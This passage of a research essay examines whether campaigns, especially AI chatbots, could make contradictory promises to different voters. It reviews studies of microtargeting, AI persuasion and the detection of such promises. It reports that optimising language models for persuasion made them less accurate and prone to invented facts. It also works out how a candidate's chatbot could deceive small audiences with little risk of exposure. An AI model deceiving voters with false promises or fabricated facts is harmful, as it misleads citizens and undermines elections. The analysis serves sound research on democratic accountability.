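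The complaints concern how the parties chose who saw their ads. Facebook had inferred people's political opinions, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive, and noyb argues that the parties had no right to use them for advertising. A party that sent one honest message to everyone Facebook had classed as left-wing would have broken the same rule. noyb also objects to contradictory promises, and later said that some parties' ads had implied "diametrically opposed policies", but a ruling in its favour would not establish that any party had contradicted itself. The FDP, whose ads are the usual example, was not among the six parties in the complaints, though Berlin's data protection authority opened its own investigation into the party soon afterwards.

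Just before the next federal election, in February 2025, the authorities had not decided any of the complaints. noyb's *C061-01 Ökologisch-Demokratische Partei (ÖDP)*, a case log, still listed the complaint against the Ecological Democrats as pending three years and four months after noyb filed it. The EU's data protection supervisor has found that the European Commission targeted political ads unlawfully, but that decision also concerned personal data.

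Accounts of the 2025 campaign disagree about how much the parties had changed. *The Strategic Use of Microtargeting* (Repp, 2026) drew on three expert interviews, social media posts and advertising data, and concluded that parties had largely given up direct profiling and relied on platforms' recommendation software to find receptive viewers. noyb's first review of the ads found that some parties had switched from targeting political opinions to targeting stand-ins for them, such as an interest in bands popular on the right. Both accounts could be true of different parties. Neither compares the promises a party made to different audiences. That comparison has since become harder because Meta announced that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU from October 2025.

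### Advertisers who address both sides

American evidence from the same period also depends on volunteers. The Markup's *How Facebook’s Ad System Lets Companies Talk Out of Both Sides* used ads that a New York University browser extension had collected between June 2020 and March 2021. The ads came with Facebook's explanation of why the user saw them, so reporters could identify advertisers that had targeted liberals and conservatives separately.

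| Advertiser | To liberals | To conservatives | Kind of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Voters Vote, a campaign to open Florida's party primaries | "Every voter" would get a say | "Every American taxpayer" would get a say | Tone |
| Comcast, a cable company | Internet access for children from low-income families | "#1 employer of veterans" | Choice of issue |
| ExxonMobil, an oil company | Research on capturing carbon | Keeping "unnecessary regulations" from slowing energy growth | Selective disclosure |

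ExxonMobil is the most striking of these. The Markup found 18 of its ads aimed at liberals and 15 aimed at conservatives, and many of them implied opposite views on how urgent climate change is. But the company could capture carbon and lobby against regulation at the same time, so the ads did not commit it to anything it couldn't do. ExxonMobil is also a poor guide to how candidates behave, because it wanted goodwill and would not face an election four years later over whether it had kept its word.

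The Markup looked for politicians using microtargeted ads to make contradictory promises and noted that "few examples have surfaced." Few political advertisers advertised to partisans on both sides, and those that did were mostly trade groups and ballot campaigns like All Voters Vote. A candidate who advertises only to her own supporters has little reason to contradict herself. Bridget Barrett, who researches political communication, said most companies don't split their message by party because "good, consistent branding is hard enough to do for one audience."

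### Studies of whole campaigns

A few pairs of conflicting ads can't show how often campaigns contradict themselves, because nobody knows how many ads the pairs came from. Studies that collect all of a campaign's ads avoid this problem, but so far they have mostly measured other things.

Researchers compared candidates' ads in the 2018 US midterms on television, where everyone in a region sees the same ad, and on Facebook, where campaigns can choose who sees each one. They collected the ads of 7,298 candidates for Congress and state offices, of whom 1,032 had used both. They trained software to estimate how liberal or conservative each ad appeared from its words, images and sound. The same candidate's ads varied more on Facebook than on television. The Facebook ads also appeared further from the centre, by about 0.125 points on a scale where Pramila Jayapal, a leader of the progressive Democrats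 in the House, and Josh Gottheimer, a leading moderate, are 0.65 points apart.

Men also tended to see a more right-wing version of a candidate than women did. An ad seen only by men aged 18 to 25 would be about ten percentage points less likely to mention health care than an ad from the same candidate seen only by women of that age. The data cannot show whether candidates planned these differences or Facebook's delivery software produced them.

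This variation does not measure contradiction. If Hadley talks about policing in one ad and night buses in another, the software will score the first as more conservative, although she can easily act on both. But if she told renters "I will cap rents" and landlords "I will not cap rents", the software might give the two ads similar scores because they share nearly all their words.

The Facebook ads were about ten percentage points less likely than the same candidate's television ads to mention any of the policy issues that the researchers tracked, and they attacked opponents less. Candidates seem to have used Facebook mainly to rally people who already supported them. An ad that asks supporters to volunteer has little room for promises, so it is unlikely to contradict what the candidate promises other voters.

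In *A Consistent Picture*, Haßler, Wurst and colleagues (2024) compared 1,029 ordinary Facebook posts, 1,197 posts that parties paid to promote and 2,643 ads from Germany's 2021 campaign. In their ordinary posts, parties concentrated on the issues that voters already associate with them. In paid posts and ads, most parties highlighted social policy instead, even when it was not their usual subject. This is a difference in choice of issue, and it fits earlier reports of German campaigning. Before the 2019 European election, the European Data Journalism Network's *How parties court voters online* (2019) described the SPD tailoring its ads by gender and the CDU targeting individual regions.

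Counting topics, however, can miss differences in what candidates promise, which matter most here. A candidate who discussed only rents, but promised each group something different about them, would appear perfectly consistent.

The *Final 2024 Report* (2024) from Syracuse University's Institute for Democracy, Journalism and Citizenship also sorted ads from the 2024 US presidential election by topic. Kamala Harris's ads dealt with the economy, health, women's issues and cultural issues. Donald Trump's ads mentioned policy less often and, when they did, stuck to the economy, immigration and governance, which included election integrity. These findings show differences between the candidates but provide little evidence about whether either of them told voters incompatible things.

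The same report does contain one clear case of opposite messages, though neither candidate sent them. Two linked Facebook pages, Future Coalition PAC and FC PAC, belonged to a network of groups that Elon Musk had helped fund. They ran ads saying that Harris supported Israel in Michigan, which has a large Muslim population, and ads saying that she sympathised with the Palestinians in Pennsylvania, which has a large Jewish population. The pages spent an estimated $338,578 on 44 ads, which people saw about 21 million times.

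These ads described an opponent's views and promised nothing, so they are not contradictory commitments. Harris had expressed both support for Israel and concern for Palestinians, and each set of ads featured the position its audience would dislike. But the ads show that a well-funded group was willing to pay for opposite messages when no candidate had to answer for them. Researchers noticed the opposite messages because Meta's archive lists the state where each ad ran. If the group had split its audience by religion within one state, those listings would not have revealed the difference.

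### Why the true rate is unknown

The German data allow an estimate of how much a volunteer panel would miss. About 61 million people could vote in 2021, so the 17,451 extension users were roughly one voter in 3,500. If they were a random sample, and a party sent one promise to n voters and the opposite promise to another n, the chance that at least one user saw a given promise would be 1 − (1 − 1/3,500)ⁿ. The panel would reveal the contradiction only if its users saw both promises, so the chance of detecting it is that figure squared.

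| Voters who receive each promise | Chance that the panel sees a given promise | Chance that it sees both |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 94% | 89% |
| 5,000 | 76% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 6% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.08% |

Opposite promises sent to large audiences would therefore probably have appeared in the data, but those sent to a few hundred people at a time almost certainly would not have. The chance of detection was lower than the table suggests, because viewers of a late-night satire show are not a random sample of Germans, and an ad aimed at pensioners in Saxony might have reached none of them. Somebody also had to spot the two contradictory ads among 134,000.

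Official ad archives are incomplete. *ZDF Magazin Royale* found that thousands of ads were missing from Facebook's ad library, including some from parties and ministries. Facebook had also not classed most of ExxonMobil's ads as political, so researchers who searched only the political ads would have missed them.

Still, the shortage of known cases is some evidence that candidates seldom contradict themselves in mass advertising. Rivals and reporters have been looking for such cases since at least 2016, and either would have benefited from finding a single good example. The studies also suggest why contradictions might really be rare: candidates advertise mostly to their own side, their online ads contain little policy, and maintaining several messages at once is hard work.

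None of those reasons applies well to a campaign chatbot. Undecided voters like those whom Defend Our Courts texted are likely to disagree with one another about many things. Writing an extra version costs almost nothing. Voters can also raise policy themselves, so a renter and a landlord who would never have seen a Facebook ad about the rent cap can both ask Hadley's chatbot about it, and a browser extension would not record either answer.

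## Whether tailored and AI-written messages change votes

If Hadley's chatbot falsely tells a landlord that there will be no rent cap, the promise helps her only if it wins his vote. If G, the value of the extra votes such promises win, is close to zero, even a slight risk of exposure should deter her.

Many experiments test whether campaign messages work, but they do not all measure the same thing. Suppose researchers divided the city's landlords at random into four groups, sent each group something different and could see how everyone voted. Here are some made-up results.

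| What the landlords receive | Share who vote for Hadley |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| A general argument for the rent cap | 31% |
| An argument for the cap written for landlords | 31.5% |
| A promise that there will be no cap | 45% |

The message effect is the one point a general argument adds. The tailoring gain is the extra half point from rewriting that argument for landlords. The promise effect is the 14-point difference between landlords who hear a general argument for the cap and those who are told there won't be a cap. A contradictory promise wins votes through the promise effect, but most experiments have measured the other two.

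### Online ads in real campaigns

Before the 2018 US midterms, the nonprofit Progress Texas ran Facebook ads about abortion rights, health care, immigration and gun control. Each voter it targeted saw ads on only one of these issues. *The Conditional Effects of Microtargeted Facebook Advertisements on Voter Turnout* (Haenschen, 2023), a study of 871,479 people, found that the ads had no detectable effect on turnout overall. But in competitive congressional districts, the abortion ads raised predicted turnout by 1.66 points compared with a control group. Most of that increase came from women.

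This could mean that ads work when the issue, the audience and the election all fit, or it could be luck. Four issues in two kinds of district make eight comparisons, and if none of the ads had worked, there would still be about a 34% chance that at least one comparison passed the usual 5% test. Haenschen's explanation is plausible: the message resonated because Texas had been hostile to abortion rights. But a campaign would have needed to know that in advance. Exposure to the ads was also low. Haenschen told News@Northeastern (*Do Facebook ads win elections?*, 2022) that people saw them 2.5 million times in seven weeks, or about three times per person targeted.

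In 2020, Acronym, a left-leaning group, ran an eight-month, $8.9 million ad campaign against Donald Trump. It targeted two million voters it considered persuadable in five battleground states and withheld the ads from a random control group. People in the treatment group received an average of 754 ads. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of digital advertising on turnout*, estimated that the campaign changed overall turnout by −0.06 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among people who leaned towards Trump.

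Acronym spent roughly $4.50 per person. If 0.4% of Biden leaners voted because of the ads, each of those extra votes cost about $1,100. That figure leaves out Trump leaners who stayed home because of the ads and anyone who switched candidates. Aggarwal and colleagues could not observe switching.

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to remove all political ads from some users' feeds in the six weeks before the 2020 election. The experiment included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of Trump, political knowledge or donations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a change in turnout as large as one percentage point.

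For some Facebook users, Allcott and colleagues removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters. This comes close to testing microtargeting alone, and it cut the average user's presidential ads from 4.7 a week to 0.55. Trump's vote appeared to rise slightly in this group, but the rise was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Removing all political ads had no such effect.

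The null result partly reflects how the parties used their ads. Most presidential ads went to people who already supported the party. Of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade anyone. Undecided voters saw fewer ads than decided voters. The experiment is good evidence that the 2020 ads changed little, but weaker evidence about the effect of a campaign aimed mainly at undecided voters.

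The evidence also comes from a presidential race, in which voters heard about the candidates constantly. Aggarwal and colleagues and Allcott and colleagues both suggest that ads could have larger effects in less visible elections. A race for mayor is less visible, and many of Hadley's voters may know nothing about her except what she sends them.

### Rewriting the argument for each reader

The case that tailoring makes messages much more persuasive rests mostly on survey experiments. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested a set of ads and used the results to predict which ad would work best on whom. When all the ads argued for the same policy, this method was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the other strategies they tried. But the advantage came mainly from one of their two policies. In *Eight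 weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out that the ads clearly shifted opinion on an immigration policy only when they were targeted, whereas randomly chosen ads also changed minds about a universal basic income.

Two other results from Tappin and colleagues make the 70% less impressive. They found no sign that targeting people by more than one characteristic helped, so a campaign with thousands of facts about each voter might do no better than one that knew only their party. The advantage of targeting also shrank when they used the data to choose which issue to raise with each person, which is the kind of tailoring campaigns practise most.

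The gain from tailoring also depends on how well the untailored message works. If a general ad moves opinion by 3 points in a survey, a 70% improvement adds about 2 points. If the same ad moves votes by 0.3 points in a real election, the same improvement adds only about 0.2 points.

The first tests with language models used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which developers have long since replaced, and found modest gains at best. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reported that people rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their personality. Such ratings are weak evidence because how persuasive people think a message is rarely matches how much it changes minds, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots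 Pose*.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured opinions rather than votes. They tested political messages written by GPT-4 on 8,587 people. The messages were persuasive, but those that drew on the reader's personal details were not significantly more persuasive than those that didn't. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) similarly found that neither tailoring a message nor turning it into a conversation worked much better than one generic message.

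A far larger experiment, published in *Science* in December 2025, confirmed that the gain is small. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with nearly 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues, and gave some models the person's demographic details or initial opinion. *Tailored to you* (2026), a review of research on personalised AI, reports that this information had a small effect compared with the model's size, its training and the rhetorical strategy in its instructions. Hackenburg's team supplied the information in several ways, including by training models to use it, so clumsy instructions probably don't explain the result.

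Tailoring can backfire if the data about the recipient are wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that donation appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals tailored to a different type of person did worse than generic ones in both experiments. A campaign that mistakes a renter for a landlord could therefore lose more than it would have gained by guessing correctly.

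Even an ordinary chatbot can respond to what a person has just written. An experiment that compares it with a "personalised" chatbot therefore measures only the added effect of giving the chatbot information about the person beforehand. These results do not show that chatbots fail to adapt to the listener.

### Persuasion by conversation

Conversation appears to persuade voters much more than the use of personal data does. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with a language model that supported one of the leading candidates in a national election. They ran the experiment before the 2024 US election and before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

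*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that about two months before the 2024 US election, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the effect of conventional ads tested in 2016 and 2020. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. These figures are average changes in support, not the percentage of voters who switched candidates. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters' attitudes and voting intentions by about 10 points.

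Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about the candidates' personalities. This suggests that voters care what a candidate would do, which also makes false promises tempting.

The Science experiment showed how much developers could increase such effects. Vargiu and Nai report that the most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at first. The same combination also made the models less accurate. David Rand, a senior author on both the Nature and Science papers, suspects that a model made to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts making them up.

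Researchers have also compared chatbots with the ads campaigns already use. In the first of Chen and colleagues' two 2025 experiments, 5,198 people either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college tuition for illegal immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case for it, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. In the second experiment, a newer Claude model did no better than real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

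Later models were more persuasive than campaign ads. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that four models available in August 2025 raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign ad. When the models argued against a higher minimum wage, they shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an ad, though the ad figure came from the earlier experiment and was adjusted for differences between the participants. In another test that November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect (18.7 points) and Grok 4 the smallest (11.8).

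The chatbots were also more persuasive than skilled debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than that. The debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

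The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more and writing faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This matters for campaigns that text voters, because few people want to read a 294-word text. A chatbot that keeps its texts short may be only as persuasive as a champion debater, but a mayoral candidate could use it for 3,000 conversations and couldn't afford to hire champion debaters for that many.

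All of these results concern opinions or intentions, but a vote is an action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which language models urged people in Britain to sign real petitions, which meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Opinions were a poor guide to actions, because the models and strategies that changed the most opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures. For example, filling the conversation with information was among the best ways to change opinions, but it increased signatures the least of the eight strategies tested.

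The effect on opinions came mostly from people who had not supported the petition, while the effect on signing came mostly from people who already did. If voting works the same way, Hadley's chatbot could gain her more votes by getting renters who like the cap to vote than by winning over landlords who hate it, and she would not have to contradict herself. But signing a petition during a paid survey is easier than going to a polling station, so the effect on voting may not be the same size.

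### Getting voters into the conversation

Nearly all of these chatbots talked to people whom researchers had paid to take part, but a campaign has to find its own audience. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that this costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with chatbots and $100 with conventional methods. Their estimate has become the standard comparison between chatbots and ads.

In the 2024 election, showing a YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip cost about $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each. The survey had found a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, but people in a survey are more attentive than people waiting for a video to start. Chen and colleagues therefore assumed that only 1% of the effect, or 0.05 points, would remain in the real world. At that rate, persuading one voter takes 2,000 views and costs $100.

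Researchers spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to talk about politics with an AI chatbot, and 55 people did. Each conversation cost $3.68, including 5 cents for running the model. If each had the full 5-point effect, persuading one voter would take 20 conversations and cost $74. Offering people a dollar to take part lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, lowered it to $48.

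So the comparison discounts the ads by 99% but doesn't discount the chatbots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison a way of setting bounds. The 99% discount comes from the lowest guess among the 12 experts they surveyed, which was 1%. The median guess was 14%. Applying the same discount to both methods changes the answer completely.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per persuaded voter, YouTube ad | Cost per persuaded voter, chatbot recruited through unpaid Meta invitation |
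|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | about $7,400 |
| 14% | about $7 | about $530 |
| 100% | $1 | $74 |

Applying the same discount to chatbots and ads is probably unfair to chatbots, because people who choose to answer a chatbot are paying attention, and people who see an ad may not be. But Chen and colleagues noticed that people who came through Meta engaged less than the paid participants did, so some discount is necessary. The newer models' larger effects would lower the chatbot's cost, but not nearly enough for the published evidence to show which method is cheaper.

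Another problem for chatbots is that few of the people contacted talk to them. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing their Meta ad to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations of at least two messages from the user, and about 57,000 votes. Defend Our Courts' chatbot, which reached people by text, had roughly 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin. If each had the full lasting effect of 5 points, the chatbot would have won about 500 votes, or one for every 2,200 people texted. However, Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told Javaid that some people talk to his firm's chatbot for hours.

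In the months before the 2026 midterms, Velez and colleagues ran the most realistic test so far. They built their own AI assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

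Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. Velez and colleagues also calculated how people would have voted on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted the calculated vote by 21 points, compared with 1 point for the quiet persuasion, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The quiet assistant rarely had an opportunity to present its arguments about a basic income. Although the researchers had chosen a topic that comes up in talk about jobs and money, and later added news stories and prompts to encourage such talk, 40% of users never saw a basic income mentioned. But users who were likely to see more of the arguments were no more persuaded than the rest. A passing remark about a basic income in a conversation about something else seems to be a weak form of persuasion.

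A campaign chatbot does not have to hide its purpose, so it is closer to the open conversation. People in that conversation knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them and rated it as much more biased than a chatbot that talked about autumn, but they still changed their minds. So Hadley need not fear that voters will ignore a chatbot just because it belongs to her.

A campaign can't make voters talk to its chatbot. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Texting voters first is of limited help because most don't answer, and those who do may care more about politics than most voters and be harder to persuade.

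A campaign could easily test its chatbot's effect directly by having it text a random half of the campaign's voter list and then comparing the two halves' turnout in public records, as Acronym did with its ads. A survey of both halves could estimate how they voted. None of the experiments above did this with a chatbot that texts for a real candidate, so the effect of such texts on votes is still a guess based on low reply rates and conversations with paid participants.

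### Changing the promise itself

In all of these chatbot experiments, the researchers chose the position and the chatbot had to defend it. The chatbot could change its facts, tone and examples, but it could not agree to drop the policy when the other person objected, because the experiment would then have failed. A candidate who makes contradictory promises, however, does agree to drop a policy when a voter objects to it.

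The small gain from tailoring arguments is therefore a poor guide to the effect of promises. A landlord who expects a rent cap to cost him money has a reason to resist any argument for it, even one tailored to him. If Hadley tells him there will be no cap, she no longer has to persuade him that a policy against his interests is good for him, though he may still dislike her other policies or doubt her word.

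A chatbot's persuasive tactics sometimes come close to changing a campaign promise. Chen, Kalla and Le used a language model to identify the strategies that other models had used in their 2025 conversations, rather than starting from a fixed list. One of the ten strategies was offering specific policy alternatives or compromises. Such an offer commits nobody in an experiment, but a landlord could reasonably take a compromise offered by Hadley's chatbot as her promise.

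Few experiments have varied what a candidate promises in a real election. In the best-known one, described in *Clientelism and Voting Behavior*, Wantchekon (2003) persuaded political parties to campaign differently in randomly chosen villages during Benin's 2001 presidential election. Some villages heard promises of jobs and projects for their own area, and others heard the same candidate's plans for the whole country. The local promises generally won more votes, although the difference varied by candidate and between men and women.

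The experiment changed the promises themselves, not just the arguments, and it is evidence that G can be large. But the promises of local benefits were compatible with the national plans, so the experiment tested something closer to selective disclosure. Villagers also heard the messages together at meetings, and promises of government jobs may influence voters more in Benin than a line in a text message would in Hadley's city.

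The Philippine experiment by Cruz, Keefer and colleagues used promises that candidates had actually made. The researchers asked mayoral candidates how they would divide the local budget among services, and gave the answers to randomly chosen voters before the election. Those voters were more likely to choose the candidate whose plans were closest to what they wanted, even though candidates there often buy votes with cash.

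A candidate could therefore gain by telling each voter that her plans match his. The experiment did not test this, because voters received the candidates' real plans from researchers who had no stake in the outcome. A promise from the candidate's own chatbot is easier to doubt. If only half the landlords believed "no cap", the promise would have roughly half the effect. In the cheap-talk models, the effect falls to zero when nobody believes the promise.

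The senators' tailored letters won support while leaving about half their readers unaware of how the senator had voted, which suggests how much a candidate can gain without changing the promise. Rand similarly warns that chatbots' arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". If selective disclosure already wins over many of the people a false promise would, the false promise adds little support and carries more risk.

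G also depends on how many people hear the promise. Suppose the city has 20,000 landlords, Hadley texts them all, and 1% reply. If her chatbot promises those 200 people that there will be no cap, and the promise has the 14-point effect from the made-up example, she gains 28 votes. Even if the promise persuaded half of them, she would gain only 100. She could instead put "no cap" in the first text, but then 20,000 people would have the promise in writing. If every landlord read it and the effect were the same, she would gain 2,800 votes, enough to decide many mayoral elections.

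## How contradictions come to light and how voters respond

If Hadley sends 20,000 landlords a written promise of "no cap", any of them could show it to a renter, a rival or a reporter. Only 200 could do so if her chatbot makes the promise just to landlords who reply. Whether this should worry her depends on how likely both promises are to become public, whether people believe the evidence, and how many voters then turn against her.

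### Who could expose her

A landlord who likes what the chatbot told him has little reason to publish it, and he doesn't know that it contradicts anything. The message is more likely to be exposed by someone who was never meant to get it, such as a renter whom the campaign's data wrongly lists as an owner. In 2012 a bartender at a private fundraiser recorded Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president, telling donors that 47% of Americans depended on the government. Campaign staff and the chatbot's vendor could also leak Hadley's promises.

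Hadley's opponent has the strongest motive to expose contradictions in her messages, and some of his supporters are probably on her contact list. But voters have reason to distrust what one candidate says about another. In *Message Distortion as a Campaign Strategy*, Somer-Topcu and Tavits (2020) argue that parties misrepresent their rivals' policies, and that this makes it harder for voters to tell where those rivals stand. Even a true accusation against Hadley can therefore look like a distortion to voters.

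Journalists are more credible and reach people whom the campaign never contacted. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Firing Up the Base Can Backfire in Political Campaigns* describes research by Pinar Yildirim and Camilo García-Jimeno, who found that speeches aimed at loyal supporters can put off undecided voters when the media cover the speeches widely. Those speeches were already public, but to report on private messages, a journalist first needs to find a recipient who is willing to talk.

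### The chance of a leak

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one recipient in 2,000 makes a message public. If recipients decide independently, the calculation is the same as for the German volunteer panel. A promise sent to n people becomes public with probability 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ, and if each of the two promises goes to n people, the probability that both become public is that figure squared.

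| People who receive each promise | Chance that a given promise leaks | Chance that both leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 15% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.24% |

Hadley could use a language model to phrase "no cap" in 10,000 ways and send every landlord a unique text. Each text would have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaking, but they all make the same promise, so any one of them would be enough evidence. The chance that at least one leaks is still 99.3%, so to keep the promise secret, she would have to make it to fewer people.

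She could still deceive many people by spreading her contradictions over many local issues. If she makes one pair of opposite promises, each to 5,000 people, there is an 84% chance that both leak. If she instead makes 50 unrelated pairs, on issues such as bus stops and parking schemes, and sends each promise to 100 people, she still reaches 10,000 people in total. About five of the 100 promises will probably leak, but most of those will look harmless on their own. The chance that both promises in at least one pair leak is only about 11%.

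Some of the formula's assumptions understate her risk. If the rent cap is in her published programme, only the promise to landlords has to leak, so with 100 recipients her risk is 4.9% instead of 0.24%. One leak also prompts people to look for another. Suppose a landlord publishes "no cap", a newspaper asks renters what they were told, and each renter who received the opposite promise has a one-in-50 chance of coming forward. With 100 such renters, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. If the same holds whichever promise leaks first, the chance that both come out rises from 0.24% to about 8%.

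Even so, a candidate is much less likely to be caught when the audiences are small. At the assumed rate, and if no newspaper helps expose the contradiction, a candidate who would not accept a 19% chance of being caught could still make opposite promises to about 1,100 people on each side.

### Denying a screenshot

Anyone can fake a screenshot of a text message, so Hadley can deny sending it. She can also say that a prankster tricked the chatbot or that an outside group sent the text.

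Such a denial is most believable when there is only one screenshot. If the public wants at least two recipients of each promise to come forward, the chance that they will is still 92% when each promise went to 10,000 people, but about 1 in 700,000 when each went to 100. Varied wording does help Hadley here, because two landlords who chatted with a bot had different conversations and can't vouch for each other's, whereas thousands of people who received the same mass text can compare identical copies.

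But a false denial is risky, because a recipient can hand a reporter the phone itself, with the whole conversation and the campaign's number on it, and the vendor may have kept a copy. If more recipients then come forward, it will be clear that Hadley lied to the whole city. Romney, who was on video, did not deny his remarks.

### Reading a message meant for someone else

When a private message becomes public, many of its readers belong to groups the candidate was not addressing. In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, Hersh and Schaffner (2013) used several survey experiments to test how such readers react. Voters rarely preferred an appeal to their own group over a general one. "Mistargeted" voters, who saw an appeal to a group they didn't belong to, penalised the candidate enough to cancel out any gain from targeting.

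*When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2011), an early version of the research, describes an experiment from October 2010. In it, 2,500 Americans read about a fictional candidate for Congress named Williams, who had vowed to "work hard on behalf of" the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. They then rated their likelihood of voting for him from 0 to 100. Williams averaged about 50 when he appealed to the middle class and mostly around 30 when he named a narrower group.

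Union members and Latinos did not clearly reward the candidate for naming them, but born-again Christians did if he was a Republican. Compared with an appeal to the middle class, his vow to religious conservatives raised support among born-again Christians by about 23 points and lowered it among other people by about 30. These estimates imply that a Republican who sends that vow to a list of people identified as born-again Christians gains support only if at least 57% of them are correctly identified.

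The penalty is partly due to the popularity of the alternative, an appeal to the middle class. In a poll that Hersh and Schaffner cite, 86% of Americans placed themselves somewhere in the middle class, so a candidate who names any other group gives up an appeal to nearly everyone. Williams's vow was also too vague to be a promise in the strict sense.

A candidate could try to avoid contradictions by taking one position and tailoring only the reasons for it. In *Costly Values*, Peterson and Simonovits (2017) tested this approach in two survey experiments about a politician's stance on taxes. Justifications aimed at particular groups changed those groups' support only slightly, and the results ruled out large benefits. The justifications could also reduce support when they reached people they were not meant for.

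Even the intended reader may object to a message that is tailored too closely. In *How Much Tailoring Is too Much?*, Gahn asked 3,217 Germans in the summer of 2021 to rate campaign messages tailored to varying degrees, and found a backlash against highly tailored ones.

None of the candidates in these experiments had deceived anyone. A landlord who reads Hadley's promise to renters learns that she is courting other people and that she may have lied to him. He should therefore react more strongly than the participants did, but the experiments don't show how much more strongly.

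### Punishing a broken promise

There is more evidence on politicians who break public promises. Schneider and Thomson (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept?*, studied governing parties in 69 elections across 14 countries between 1977 and 2015. These parties lost an average of 4.6 points of the vote. A party that broke about 40% of its promises could expect to lose about 5 points, and one that broke all of them could expect to lose 15. Parties that kept every promise had no significant loss. Earlier research that Schneider and Thomson review suggests that voters punish broken promises most heavily on issues they care about a great deal, such as immigration and health care.

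Schneider and Thomson controlled for the state of the economy, but unpopular governments may break more promises for reasons that also lose them votes. To isolate the effect of a broken promise, they ran a survey experiment in the United States in 2024. Each respondent read about Gary Clark, a fictional state legislator from the respondent's own party, who had promised to vote on corporate tax breaks the way the respondent wanted. On average, respondents rated Clark's likeability at 6.75 out of 10 when he kept his promise and 4.37 when he broke it. The rating for breaking it was only slightly higher, at 4.81, when respondents also read that the world economy had changed since the campaign.

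Most of that fall came from how Clark voted, not from his breaking a promise. When he broke his promise, he also voted against what the respondent wanted. Other respondents read only a vague statement from him about helping the economy, and their rating of him also fell, from 6.74 to 4.89, when he voted against what they wanted. So the vote itself lowered his rating by about 1.9 points, and having promised otherwise lowered it by about another half a point.

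If the same is true in Hadley's city, landlords who get a rent cap will be angry mainly about the cap. Renters, who wanted one, may not mind that she promised landlords the opposite. *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and Backfire* (Gooch, 2022) reviews research in which voters did not punish politicians for moving towards the voters' own position, though they judged recent changes more harshly than old ones.

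### Whose side the politician is on

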